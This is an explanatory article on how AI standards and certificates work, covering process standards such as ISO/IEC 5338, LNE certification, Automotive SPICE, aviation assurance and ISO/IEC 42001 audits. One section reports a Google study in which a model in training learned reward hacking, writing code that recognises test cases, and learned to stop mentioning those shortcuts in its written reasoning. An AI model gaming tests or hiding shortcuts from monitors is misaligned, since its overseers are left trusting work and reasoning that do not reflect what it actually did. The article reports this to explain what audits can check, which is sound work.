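# Process, Management-System and Service Standards for AI: What Each Type of Certificate Can Verify

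## What standards specify and how conformity is checked

Suppliers of AI systems can back their claims about quality and safety with a certificate, which is a statement by an independent body that something meets a published standard. If a hospital is choosing software to flag suspicious scans and a bidder encloses a certificate, the hospital first has to find out what the certificate covers. It may cover the software itself, the way the bidder's engineers develop software, the way its managers direct the company's work on AI, or the service the hospital will receive after signing the contract. Standards bodies write standards for all four, and the evidence behind a certificate depends heavily on which of them it covers.

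A standard is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for people to use repeatedly. Many standards in this field come from two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work through national members and publish jointly on information technology and on certification. A standard can be as simple as the √2:1 ratio behind A4 paper, an example given in AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*. It can also guide an organisation through open-ended work such as managing its effects on the environment and society.

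### What the requirements apply to

ISO/IEC Guide 2, the basic vocabulary of standardisation, classifies standards by what has to meet their requirements. Electropedia's *process standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces the definition from the Guide's 2004 edition, which says that a process standard specifies the requirements a process must meet "to establish its fitness for purpose". HZN's *Types of standards*, a list from the Croatian standards institute, uses the same wording for processes and nearly the same wording for products and services. It suggests laundering, hotel-keeping, transport, car-servicing, telecommunications, insurance, banking and trading as fields for service standards, all of which are older than the AI industry.

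Product, process and service standards set requirements for different things. A product standard for scan-reading software could set a maximum rate of missed tumours on a specified set of images. A process standard could require the engineers to record where their training images came from and to retest the software before each release. ISO/IEC 5338 covers processes of this sort across the life cycle of AI systems. A service standard could set how quickly the supplier must answer a fault report. A sound development process makes accurate software more likely, but showing that the process is fit for its purpose does not show that the software is.

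HZN's list also includes terminology, testing and interface standards, among others, but not management-system standards. That category came later, and ISO and IEC define it in the rules for their own committees. The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines a management system as the interacting elements through which an organisation establishes policies and objectives, together with the processes to achieve them. The elements include structure, roles, planning and operation. ISO 9001 is a management-system standard for quality, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. In May, ISO (2026) told its committees to keep applying the edition of the Directives then in force until 5 October 2026, and the 2026 edition after that.

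Under the Directives, a management-system standard "shall not include directly related product or service specifications, test methods, performance levels" or any other standardisation of what the organisation sells. Such a standard therefore cannot limit how often scan-reading software misses a tumour, or prescribe a test for finding out. The supplier may set its own limit as an objective, and an auditor may then ask whether the management system is capable of meeting it.

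The categories overlap. A management system includes processes by definition, so a management-system standard also sets requirements for some processes. The AI Standards Hub puts process and management standards in a single group, with risk management and transparency reporting as its AI examples. HZN notes that product standards sometimes contain processing requirements. A draft of ISO/IEC 17067, the guidelines on running certification and similar schemes, gives the example of a single assessment that covers both a product and its production process (ISO/IEC, 2025).

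The overlap is uneven, though, because a product certificate can include evidence about how the maker works and manages itself, whereas the Directives prohibit management-system standards from setting product performance limits. Mistaking a product certificate for a management certificate does little harm. The opposite mistake is more serious because the buyer then assumes the software passed a test that perhaps nobody ran.

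The hospital can avoid this fairly easily by taking the standard's number from the certificate and reading the scope clause, which is usually included in the free sample pages on standards sellers' websites. ISO/IEC 17007 (ISO/IEC, 2026), a guide for people who draft standards, advises that each standard should have a scope that specifies, explicitly or implicitly, the kind of thing its requirements apply to. The guide calls this the object of conformity assessment, shortened here to the object of conformity.

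### Requirements and guidance

A standard that contains only recommendations cannot normally support a certificate, because a certificate states that requirements have been met. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" indicates a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility or capability. An organisation can decline every recommendation without breaching the standard, so an auditor has nothing to check it against.

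Two AI documents of this kind turn up often in suppliers' material: ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing the risks of AI, and ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. A supplier may truthfully claim to follow either, and doing so may improve its work, but the claim is the supplier's own. Lists of AI rules can make this guidance look like requirements. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analyses more than 40 "regulatory documents", ranging from the EU's AI Act and data-protection law to ISO/IEC 42005 and a catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A reader who first met ISO/IEC 42005 there could easily think that a company can pass or fail it.

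The ISO/IEC Directives divide management-system standards into Type A, which provide requirements, and Type B, which provide guidance. ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, is Type A, while ISO/IEC 27003, which explains how to implement it, is Type B. A Type A document must be an International Standard, but a Type B document may also be one, so the words "International Standard" on the cover do not identify the type. Under the Directives, the scope clause of a management-system standard should make clear whether the standard is suitable for conformity assessment.

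A standard that sets requirements can also contain parts that cannot be audited against. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2015), which sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems, begins with principles such as impartiality, openness and confidentiality, but states that these are not auditable requirements in their own right.

The rule about guidance holds only "normally" because a specified requirement need not come from an international standard. ISO and IEC define a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", whether detailed or general. Somebody could therefore rewrite the recommendations of ISO/IEC 23894 as a private list of requirements and offer certificates against it. Such a certificate might be worth having, but the buyer would need to read the list, because the scheme's owner would have written it and neither ISO nor IEC would have agreed to its contents.

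### From the standard to the certificate

ISO and IEC call this checking conformity assessment and define it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It includes testing, inspection, audit and certification. Assessors follow a scheme, a set of rules that describes what is being assessed, identifies the requirements and sets the assessment method. A government, a trade association or a certifier can own a scheme.

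The ISO/IEC draft on schemes divides conformity assessment into functions. In a typical certification, an assessor first selects what to examine, often by sampling, and then determines the facts by testing, inspecting or auditing. Someone reviews whether that work was suitable and sufficient, and the certification body uses this review to decide whether the supplier has demonstrated conformity. If it has, the body issues a statement of conformity. The body then repeats some of the checks at intervals to keep the statement valid, which ISO and IEC call surveillance. According to the draft, the statement conveys assurance, but this assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

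ISO and IEC classify assessments by who controls them and what interest that party has in the product. A first-party assessment is done by the supplier, and the resulting statement is called a declaration. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as the hospital. A third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product, and only this kind can lead to certification. If the supplier hires an outside consultant to audit it and controls the work, the audit is still first-party, so the phrase "external audit" in a bid does not show which type of assessment was done.

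ISO and IEC use the word "attestation" for the issuing of any such statement, including a certificate. In accounting, however, an attestation report is an accountant's or auditor's written opinion on a provider's claims about its controls, not a certificate. Providers of online services often give these reports to their customers.

Accreditation gives the hospital a reason to trust the certifier. It is a statement by an authoritative body that a certifier, laboratory or inspection body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the process for management systems. An accreditation body, such as ANSI's own accreditation board, ANAB, evaluates the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1. The certifier audits the organisation against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, and the organisation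 receives the certificate.

Accreditation therefore describes the certifier, not the supplier or its software, and a supplier that advertises an "accredited AI system" has confused the terms. Because accreditation applies to specific activities, a certifier accredited for quality management may not be accredited for AI management. The hospital should check that the accreditation covers the standard on the certificate. Laboratories and inspection bodies are at the same level of the chain as certifiers but have their own standards, such as ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection. A new edition of that standard appeared in March 2026, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

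ANSI holds that third-party certification carries the most credibility because the certifier is independent. But the client pays the certifier that judges it, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 names this payment as a potential threat to impartiality. The standard requires certifiers to identify such threats, document how they eliminate or reduce them, and refuse the work where a relationship poses an unacceptable one. For example, a company may not certify its own wholly owned subsidiary. These rules manage the conflict of interest without removing it, so much depends on how closely the accreditation body is willing to examine certifiers. According to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*, ANAB visits certifiers' offices and watches their auditors at work, and both times it checks whether they attend to the outcomes that ISO and the accreditation bodies' association have told users to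 expect from certification.

Until the end of 2025, accreditation bodies had two international associations. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification bodies, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered mainly laboratories and inspection bodies. On 1 January 2026 a single organisation, registered in New Zealand, replaced both, as announced in IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Its members evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and one recognition arrangement replaces the earlier two, so that a certificate issued under an accreditation in one country can be accepted in another. The IAF and ILAC marks stay valid during the transition, so the presence of either is no reason to doubt a certificate.

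### Two rulebooks for certifiers

Certifiers follow different rules depending on what they certify. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs the certification of management systems. ISO/IEC 17065, *Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* (ISO/IEC, 2012), governs the certification of everything else discussed here. Process standards therefore fall under ISO/IEC 17065, even though management systems are largely made up of processes. ISO/IEC 17065 was plainly written with products in mind, since *ISO/IEC 17065:2012* (2012), from the British standards body BSI, explains that "product" in the text can be read as "process" or "service" unless a separate provision applies.

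Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certificate demonstrates that the management system conforms to the specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and has been put into effect. A system that exists only in a manual should therefore fail. The organisation sets the policy and objectives itself. According to the standard, every audit samples the management system and so does not guarantee complete conformity, and the client, not the certifier, is responsible for continuing to conform.

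Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certificate demonstrates that a product, process or service fulfils specified requirements, which can include the specifications and performance limits that management-system standards may not contain. The strength of this evidence depends on the scheme. ISO/IEC describe some schemes that combine initial testing or inspection with an assessment of the supplier's quality management, followed by surveillance using samples from the production line and the open market. Others rely on initial and repeat testing. Others consist only of type testing, in which a laboratory examines a specimen that represents the rest. ISO/IEC 17065 leaves the choice of scheme type to the scheme owner.

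A specimen is a reasonable stand-in for most manufactured goods, but a weaker one for software that its maker changes every few weeks. A hospital holding a type-test certificate for an AI system would want to know which version the laboratory tested and whether anyone has tested a later one. A certificate under ISO/IEC 17065 is therefore not automatically better than a management-system certificate. It can provide evidence about the software that a management-system certificate cannot, but only if the scheme requires the relevant check and someone keeps repeating it.

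The current edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 is ISO/IEC (2015). ISO confirmed it in 2020, and a further review closed in March 2026. For products, processes and services, the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO/IEC, 2012) was still current in mid-2026, although ISO had marked it for revision after confirming it in 2024. Its successor has reached the final-draft stage, and EVS's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body, lists it as ISO/IEC FDIS 17065:2026. Buyers may therefore see certificates from bodies working to either edition of ISO/IEC 17065 for some time.

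The table sets the types side by side, with product standards as the point of comparison.

| Type of standard | Object of conformity | Usual evidence | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The way people carry out an activity, such as developing an AI system | Records of the work, interviews, observation of the activity | Certificate where a scheme exists; otherwise the supplier's own declaration |
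| Management system | The policies, roles, controls and reviews by which an organisation directs its work | Audit of a sample of documents, records and staff | Certificate naming the organisation and the activities covered |
| Service | The service as users receive it | Checks on delivery, service records, tests of the provider's controls | Certificate, or an accountant's attestation report |
| Product | The finished thing, here an AI system | Testing or inspection of the system, sometimes with an assessment of the maker's quality management | Test report, certificate or mark of conformity |

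## Process standards for AI development

A process standard has to describe work closely enough for an outsider to tell whether somebody did it. In software and systems engineering, most such standards give each process a purpose, a list of outcomes that someone could observe if the work succeeded, and the activities (main steps) and tasks (single actions within a step) that lead to them. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, for software, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, for whole systems, both follow this pattern. An organisation can claim conformity with either standard by showing that it achieved the outcomes or that it carried out the tasks.

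Claims about tasks and claims about outcomes need different evidence. Suppose a developer checks the scans it uses to test its tumour-finding software. To support a claim about tasks, it has to show that its engineers held the required reviews, while a claim about outcomes requires evidence that the scans ended up fit for use, which is harder to prove and more useful to a hospital. An assessor usually arrives after the work is over, so both claims rest mainly on minutes, logs, test reports and version histories, nearly all written by the developer's own staff.

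### Following one activity from requirement to record

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 5338, extends the two engineering standards to AI. It lists 33 processes. Two concern buying and supplying a system, six concern the organisation behind the project, including its staffing and infrastructure, and eight concern project management, including risk and version control. The other 17 are technical and run from analysing the customer's needs to disposing of the system.

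Many of these processes would be familiar to any software engineer. The standard takes some unchanged from its two parent standards and modifies others. A few are new, including AI data engineering, which covers preparing data, and continuous validation, which covers checking a system after release. ISO/IEC 5338 explains that a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, so the data need the kind of care that programmers give to code. It also explains that the behaviour people want can change after release, which is why it calls for continuous validation. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the images going into the software change, which engineers call data drift. If radiologists revise their view of what counts as suspicious, the right answers change, which is called concept drift. Either can make the software perform worse even if nobody has modified it.

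A supplier's claim to "follow ISO/IEC 5338" can mean several things. The standard does not prescribe a life cycle, so one team may work in long phases and another in short cycles. For the modified processes, the AI-specific material is only guidance. The hospital would learn more by asking which processes the supplier applied to the software on offer and what records it kept.

The table below gives examples of such records for data preparation. LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, certifies AI development processes. *AI Processes Certification* (Delaborde, 2023), written by the head of LNE's department for evaluating AI systems, summarizes what LNE's auditors expect and lists the properties of training and test data that a developer has to control. The table's first column comes from that list, and the records and faults are examples for the scan-reading software.

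| Property of the data | Record that could show it | Fault the record could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Counts of scans by hospital, scanner model, age and sex, next to the same counts for the intended patients | Nearly all the scans came from one make of scanner |
| Uniqueness | Results of a search for duplicates, with the number removed | Some scans count several times |
| Annotation quality | Two radiologists' labels for the same scans, and how they settled disagreements | Labels mark some tumours as healthy tissue |
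| Independence of training and test sets | Patient identifiers in each set, and the program that divided them | The same patients appear in both sets |
| Traceability | A dated version number for each dataset and each model trained on it | Nobody can say which data produced the released model |

Keeping test data independent of training data is easy to get wrong. Engineers test the software on scances it did not see in training, since a model can memorise the answers to scans it has seen. But many patients have several scans. If the engineers divide the scans at random, a patient's January scan may go into training and the June scan into the test. The software may then do well partly because it recognises the patient's anatomy, and the test score will overstate how well it performs on new patients.

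To meet the requirement, the engineers split the data by patient instead of by scan. They keep the program that split it, the two lists of patient identifiers and the result of a search for identifiers that appear on both lists. An assessor picks a released version of the software, asks which datasets produced it and compares the lists. This check is quick, but neither the assessor nor the developer can do it without the right records.

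The comparison shows only that no patient is in both sets, which removes one reason to doubt the miss rate that the developer reports. It does not measure the software's miss rate or show that the test patients resemble the hospital's patients. The developer may not know enough about the hospital to say whether they do.

For ethical concerns, ISO/IEC 5338 refers readers to IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE on handling them during system design. IEEE 7000 also sets out processes, but it starts earlier, with the people the system will affect. The design team finds out what those people value, ranks those values by priority, and turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test against. For example, patients might tell a team designing scan-reading software that it should work equally well for everyone. The team could then require that the miss rate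 for women with dense breast tissue, in whom tumours are harder to see, stay within a stated margin of the overall rate.

The record links the patients' comments to the team's reasons for its priorities, and those reasons to the requirement and its test. An assessor can check whether the record is complete and whether the team consulted the people it should have. The team decides the size of the margin. Two developers could both follow IEEE 7000 faithfully and choose margins of one and ten percentage points, so a buyer who cares how large the margin is needs to see the requirement itself.

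### Pass or fail at LNE

LNE's scheme is a straightforward example of process certification for AI. In 2020, the laboratory set up a working group of developers, evaluators and users of algorithms. According to Delaborde, the group met seven times, and LNE released a first version for public comment and held mock audits. The resulting scheme is voluntary and covers AI functions that use machine learning, in any industry.

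LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, the laboratory's page for applicants, divides the work into four processes. Design turns a need into functional specifications, and development turns those into a version ready for evaluation. Evaluation checks that version against the specifications before deployment, and maintenance ensures that it continues to meet them afterwards. The scheme sets objectives without imposing technical solutions, so developers may choose their own models and tools if they can document and justify their choices.

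Some of the requirements bring an assessor quite close to evaluating the system itself. Delaborde lists acceptance criteria agreed with the customer, separate roles for development and evaluation, reproducible experiments, tests in real operating conditions, and checks on robustness and on overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and performs worse on new cases. A developer that meets all of these requirements has tested its software fairly thoroughly. However, the developer does the testing, while LNE's auditors check that it had a sound protocol, followed it and recorded the results.

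The certification has two audit stages. In the first, LNE examines the application and, according to its March 2024 brochure *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, studies the developer's documents before the main audit. In the second, the auditors visit the site, note any non-conformities (failures to meet a requirement) and write a report. LNE then considers whether the developer's corrective actions are adequate and what follow-up each non-conformity needs, and a dedicated committee makes the certification decision. A developer can be certified despite minor non-conformities. Follow-up audits take place after 12 and 24 months, and a renewal audit after three years.

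The certificate covers less than some of the language around it suggests. Delaborde says that the scheme is "not meant to certify the AI product itself" but to guarantee correct design. LNE likewise says that its standard does not set requirements for AI functions, because these depend on how people use them. On the same page, however, LNE tells developers that certification will help them "guarantee the performance of their algorithms or systems". The two statements are consistent only if performance means whatever the developer and its customer wrote into the specifications. A certified developer has a method for checking its software against those specifications, so software that misses one tumour in five would conform if the specifications allowed that miss rate.

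A testimonial on LNE's page shows how easily process certification can be mistaken for product certification. Sébastien Denaës, of the French road builder Colas, says that certifying "notre solution Infracare", a product, helped the company reassure potential customers. LNE had certified the processes behind it. The remark is not dishonest, and the audit may well have concentrated on Infracare, but a customer who read only the testimonial would think the product was certified.

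A process certificate is less closely tied to any particular system when its holder is a consultancy. The trade publication ActuIA reports that LNE certified Axionable, a French AI company with 50 employees, after auditing all of its processes, including its own project delivery method. ActuIA accurately describes the scheme as checking how the company works rather than the results. Axionable has clients in banking, energy, transport, insurance and other industries, so one certificate covers a way of working that produces many different systems, some of which Axionable may not have started when the auditors visited.

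According to Delaborde, the scheme does give buyers one document about the system itself, a product sheet on which the developer states the function's intended use, operating limits, performance, maintenance and risks. This sheet is probably more useful to the hospital than the certificate, especially if the certificate gives some reason to believe the figures. LNE also tests AI systems separately, and had evaluated more than 950 by 2023, but a supplier with a process certificate may not have paid for a test.

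### Grades in Automotive SPICE

Carmakers buy a lot of software and need to compare their suppliers' engineering. A certificate doesn't help them much with this if every bidder has one. Automotive SPICE, a scheme owned by the German automotive industry association VDA, gives grades instead.

An assessment has two dimensions, which MathWorks' *Automotive SPICE*, an introduction from the engineering-software company, sets out as a grid. Along one side are processes that the assessors have selected from a reference model. Along the other is the capability level that each process has reached. The levels run from 0 to 5:

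- **Level 0, incomplete:** the team does not achieve the purpose of the process.
- **Level 1, performed:** the team achieves the purpose, perhaps through individual effort.
- **Level 2, managed:** the team also plans and monitors the work and keeps its documents and files under control.
- **Level 3, established:** the team uses a process that the whole organisation has defined and maintains.
- **Level 4, predictable:** the organisation measures the process and keeps it within set limits.
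- **Level 5, innovating:** the organisation changes the process systematically in response to new goals.

Assessors determine a process's level by rating its attributes. Level 1 has one attribute and each higher level has two. Assessors give each attribute one of four grades: not achieved (up to 15%), partially achieved (over 15% and up to 50%), largely achieved (over 50% and up to 85%) or fully achieved (over 85%). To reach a level, a process must at least largely achieve the attributes of that level and fully achieve those of every lower level.

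Version 4.0 of *Automotive SPICE* added machine learning. The *Automotive Spice Pocket Guide* (2024), from the safety-testing company UL, lists four engineering processes for it, MLE.1 to MLE.4. They cover the requirements for the learned part of the system, its architecture, its training and the testing of the trained model. A supporting process, SUP.11, covers data management.

Suppose a supplier of pedestrian-detection software trains a model successfully, and assessors give its training process full marks at level 1. At level 2, they rate the first attribute, planning and monitoring the work, "largely achieved". They rate the second, control of files, only "partially achieved" because the team cannot say which version of the data it used for some models. The process therefore stays at level 1. Because each process is graded separately, the carmaker can see which one is weak. Under a pass-or-fail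 scheme, an auditor who found the same gap would have to decide whether it was minor, and the carmaker might never hear of it.

The assessors work from interviews and from samples of what the project produced, such as plans, requirements, datasets, test results and the links between them, so a grade describes only the projects and processes they chose to examine. A supplier can have respectable grades from an assessment that left out the machine-learning processes, so a carmaker has good reason to ask which processes were assessed before asking for the grades. VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2023) recommend a scope for assessments and give rating rules for every process in the model, including the new ones. VDA says it revised the guidelines to improve the quality and comparability of results. The percentages still express an assessor's judgement, and two assessors may well disagree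 about whether a team's achievement is 45% or 55%.

High grades are also limited because everything above level 1 concerns how the work is managed. A company that moves from level 2 to level 3 has written down a common way of training models and got its teams to use it. This probably makes good results easier to repeat, but the carmaker cannot learn from the grade how often the detector misses a pedestrian at dusk. UL covers functional safety, the discipline concerned with dangerous malfunctions, in a separate chapter.

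### Why engineers trust process evidence

A buyer who uses LNE's certificate or an Automotive SPICE grade to judge a system has to infer the system's quality from the quality of the development work. This inference has a reasonable basis in ordinary software. Software does not wear out, and every copy of a program contains the same faults, each caused by a mistake that someone made during development and nobody caught. Evidence about how a team avoids and catches mistakes is therefore also evidence about the faults likely to remain.

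Aviation relies on this argument more openly than most industries. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the standards that aviation authorities accept and examines how they could apply to learned software. The system-level standard ARP4754A defines a development assurance process meant to establish confidence that engineers worked with enough discipline to limit errors that could affect the aircraft's safety. Each aircraft function receives a development assurance level based on how severe a failure would be and what else in the design would contain it. DO-178C is the corresponding standard for software.

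At the strictest level, DO-178C requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and to trace the code back to a requirement. They must explain any code that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody intended. They must also show that their tests exercised the program's logic thoroughly. For example, if a warning sounds when the aircraft is low, the landing gear is up and the flaps are set for landing, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the other two stay the same. Four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. Testing every combination would take eight. For a decision with 20 conditions, it would take more than a million tests, compared with a minimum of 21 under DO-178C.

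These checks connect the process to the product, because an assessor who sees them done knows that each part of the program has a stated reason and that tests have exercised its decisions. This is why "we followed DO-178C" is a stronger statement than "we held regular reviews". Other aviation standards also support DO-178C. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* lists it with separate standards for assessing the safety of the whole system, developing hardware and testing equipment under environmental conditions. Process evidence supplements testing, since no feasible number of test flights could demonstrate the very low failure rates that airliners need.

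Even so, a buyer can read too much into it. A development assurance level sets how much work engineers must do, and nobody can convert it into a number of failures per hour. If the requirement for the landing-gear warning gives the wrong altitude, a disciplined team will implement, trace and test the wrong altitude. Companies that invest in their processes may also employ better engineers, so their good results may not come from the process. When customers demand records, some suppliers will produce records for the assessor that they never used in the work.

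Process evidence is more useful for finding reasons to distrust a system than for showing that it is safe. If the developer of the scan-reading software cannot show that it kept training and test patients apart, the hospital should ignore the reported accuracy. Evidence that the developer kept them apart gives the hospital some reason to take the reported accuracy seriously, but does not replace it. Records of annotation, version control and test conditions also help the hospital interpret direct evidence about the system, such as test results, but the supplier still needs to provide that evidence.

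### What changes when software learns its behaviour

The aviation argument depends on tracing requirements to code and code to tests. In a learned system, the link between requirement and code is missing. For example, the software may be required to flag tumours more than five millimetres across. Engineers assemble labelled scans, choose a type of model and run a training program, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until the model's answers match the labels. Engineers don't write any of those weights to satisfy the requirement, and reviewers can't identify which ones implement it.

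Engineers can still trace and test the code, but they learn much less from doing so. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, in the same order for every image, so scans from ten patients may exercise nearly every line. The team could then report almost complete code coverage while knowing almost nothing about which tumours the software misses. Code coverage does not measure the decisions that matter, because those are in the weights rather than in the written code.

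ISO/IEC 5338 acknowledges these difficulties. It lists features that set AI systems apart, including probabilistic decisions, which are not always correct, and behaviour that emerges from training without anyone programming it. It also says that formally testing the correctness of models "has inherent limitations and uncertainties when it comes ...". Traditional applications, it says, have fixed and well-defined requirements, whereas the requirements of AI systems can change as unforeseen situations arise in use. An evaluation process like LNE's, which checks a system against its specifications, can verify less when those specifications leave out most of what the system might encounter.

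Repeating a process does not reliably reproduce its result either. Training usually starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so two runs with the same data and procedure can produce models that have the same average score but fail on different patients. A process certificate covers both models equally, although the hospital will use only one of them.

A conventional program that worked correctly last year will generally give the same answers to the same inputs this year, and its requirements will probably still apply. A learned model also gives the same answers if nobody retrains it, but data drift can make those answers worse for current patients. The developer's records from the original project would not show this problem, because the original development was not at fault. This is why continuous validation and the maintenance process in LNE's scheme are needed. An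 annual follow-up audit can establish whether the developer is monitoring for drift, but it is too infrequent to replace that monitoring, particularly if the developer releases a new model every few weeks.

Standards writers have responded by adding processes. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* notes that the aviation standards are meant to be independent of any technology, but were written before machine learning was as mature and promising as it had become by 2021. It proposes changes to the development process to allow for learned components. VDA has similarly added machine-learning processes, and ISO/IEC has added data engineering. These additions are sensible and deal with faults that engineers have learned to expect, such as leaking test data, bad labels, unrepresentative samples and unnoticed drift. They are less useful against behaviour that nobody thought to look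 for. A trained model has no list of functions that a reviewer could read, as they could in conventional code, to find an unexplained one and ask what it is doing there.

### Training on written reasoning at Google

Process records remain valuable for learned systems because a finished model contains little information about how it came to behave as it does. An example Google published in October 2026 concerns reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. A model asked to write a working program might instead write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to catch such shortcuts.

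The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong. Google wanted to estimate what happens when a model's written reasoning affects its score in training, so it analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model.

Over the course of the run, the model learned to mention shortcuts less while taking at least as many. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone monitoring only the reasoning. But features of its solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts also increased by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly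 quadrupled.

Google's researchers identified the silent shortcuts by examining the model's solutions, and a skilled outside tester could do the same with a finished model. The tester might get a similar figure for the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned, but could not tell from that figure alone that the share had been much lower at the start of the run, or why it had risen. To learn that, Google needed solutions and reasoning from different points in the run, and had to know that the training had put pressure on the reasoning.

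It also needed a comparison with a similar run in which Google had hidden the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which Google treats as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The comparison makes the main alternative explanation, that models simply stop mentioning shortcuts as training goes on, less likely. However, one comparison from small runs does not establish how large the effect would be in a production model.

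A process audit probably would not have found this effect. LNE's requirements, as Delaborde summarises them, include archiving models and development tools and controlling the learning process, so a certified developer should have much of the necessary material. But the summary dates from 2023, before models of this kind were in wide use, and does not mention training on written reasoning. An auditor with a few days on site and a list of requirements from that time would have had no particular reason to examine the relevant records. Google's researchers found the effect because they went back to an existing run to look for it.

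A customer who relies on a model's written reasoning to supervise it could ask the developer whether any reward or penalty in training depended on that reasoning, and whether the developer kept records to prove it. A process standard could turn both questions into requirements. Meeting them would take little work if the developer kept the settings and samples from the start. A customer with access only to the finished model has no reliable way to find the answer.

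## Management-system standards and the audit behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Management-system standards set requirements for how an organisation makes decisions, assigns responsibility and corrects its mistakes. They address problems that good records alone don't prevent. For example, a developer can carefully document how it trained a model and still have nobody with the authority to delay the model's release. The main management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It specifies an AI management system (AIMS) for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. The hospital buying scan-reading software could therefore seek a certificate for its use of AI, and the supplier could seek one for its development work.

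### The plan-do-check-act cycle

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the plan-do-check-act cycle. An organisation decides what it wants to achieve and how it will handle the risks, puts the plan into effect, checks the results, changes what did not work, and then repeats the cycle. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out that the standard shares this cycle and its clause structure with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. A company that already holds an information-security certificate can therefore reuse some of its arrangements, such as internal audits and management meetings.

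The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. Clauses 4 to 7 mostly cover planning and preparation, and Clauses 8 to 10 cover doing, checking and acting. The examples in the table are for the scan-reading software.

| Clause | What the organisation does | Example at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decides what the AIMS covers and whose needs it has to consider | Includes the scan-reading software and leaves out a chatbot for booking appointments |
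| 5. Leadership | Adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities | Names the manager who can delay a release |
| 6. Planning | Assesses risks and impacts, chooses controls and sets objectives | Sets the highest miss rate it will accept |
| 7. Support | Provides resources, competent staff and communication | Keeps proof that the people labelling scans have the right training |
| 8. Operation | Carries out the planned assessments and controls, and records the results | Repeats the risk assessment before releasing a new model |
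| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitors the system, audits itself and has managers review the results | Reports miss rates from each hospital to a quarterly meeting |
| 10. Improvement | Corrects failures and deals with their causes | Finds out why a model missed small tumours and changes the training data |

Most of these requirements concern whether an organisation has certain arrangements and uses them. For Clause 5, the *ISO 42001 Interactive Compliance Checklist*, which the certifier LRQA wrote for its clients, has managers check whether they have shown commitment to the AIMS, whether the AI policy fits the company's strategy and whether staff know their roles. Clause 7 requires an organisation to keep evidence of its people's competence and make them aware of the AI policy, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy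 staff. An outsider can check all of this without running the software.

### Risks, impacts and controls

Clause 6 deals most directly with the AI system itself. According to Speeki, a compliance company, the organisation sets criteria for evaluating and accepting AI risks, identifies their sources, and analyses their likelihood and consequences. The supplier might list the risk that a hospital's new scanner will make the software miss more tumours. If the risk exceeds what the criteria allow, the supplier has to treat it, perhaps by tracking the miss rate for each scanner model and requiring a radiologist to read every scan as well.

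The standard also requires an assessment of the system's impact on individuals, groups and society. According to IAPP, the assessment must cover the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. An impact assessment differs from a business risk assessment, and the difference matters when the supplier and the patient would suffer very different losses. If the system misses a tumour, the patient loses the chance of early treatment, while a supplier with limited liability might lose very little. A supplier that assessed only its own exposure could therefore give missed tumours low priority.

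To treat its risks, the organisation chooses controls, which are measures such as a policy, a review or a technical safeguard. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 of them under nine objectives. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page for customers of a company that sells AI voice agents, names the nine groups:

- policies on AI
- internal organisation
- resources for AI systems
- assessment of impacts
- the AI system life cycle
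- data
- information for interested parties
- use of AI systems
- relationships with third parties and customers

Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls, and Annex C lists sources of risk such as model drift and lack of explainability.

An organisation need not adopt all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it uses, those it leaves out and its reasons. A hospital that only buys AI software could leave out a control on preparing training data because it does not train models. The software's supplier could hardly give the same reason. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page on its own certification, says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", though it supplies a framework and a checklist.

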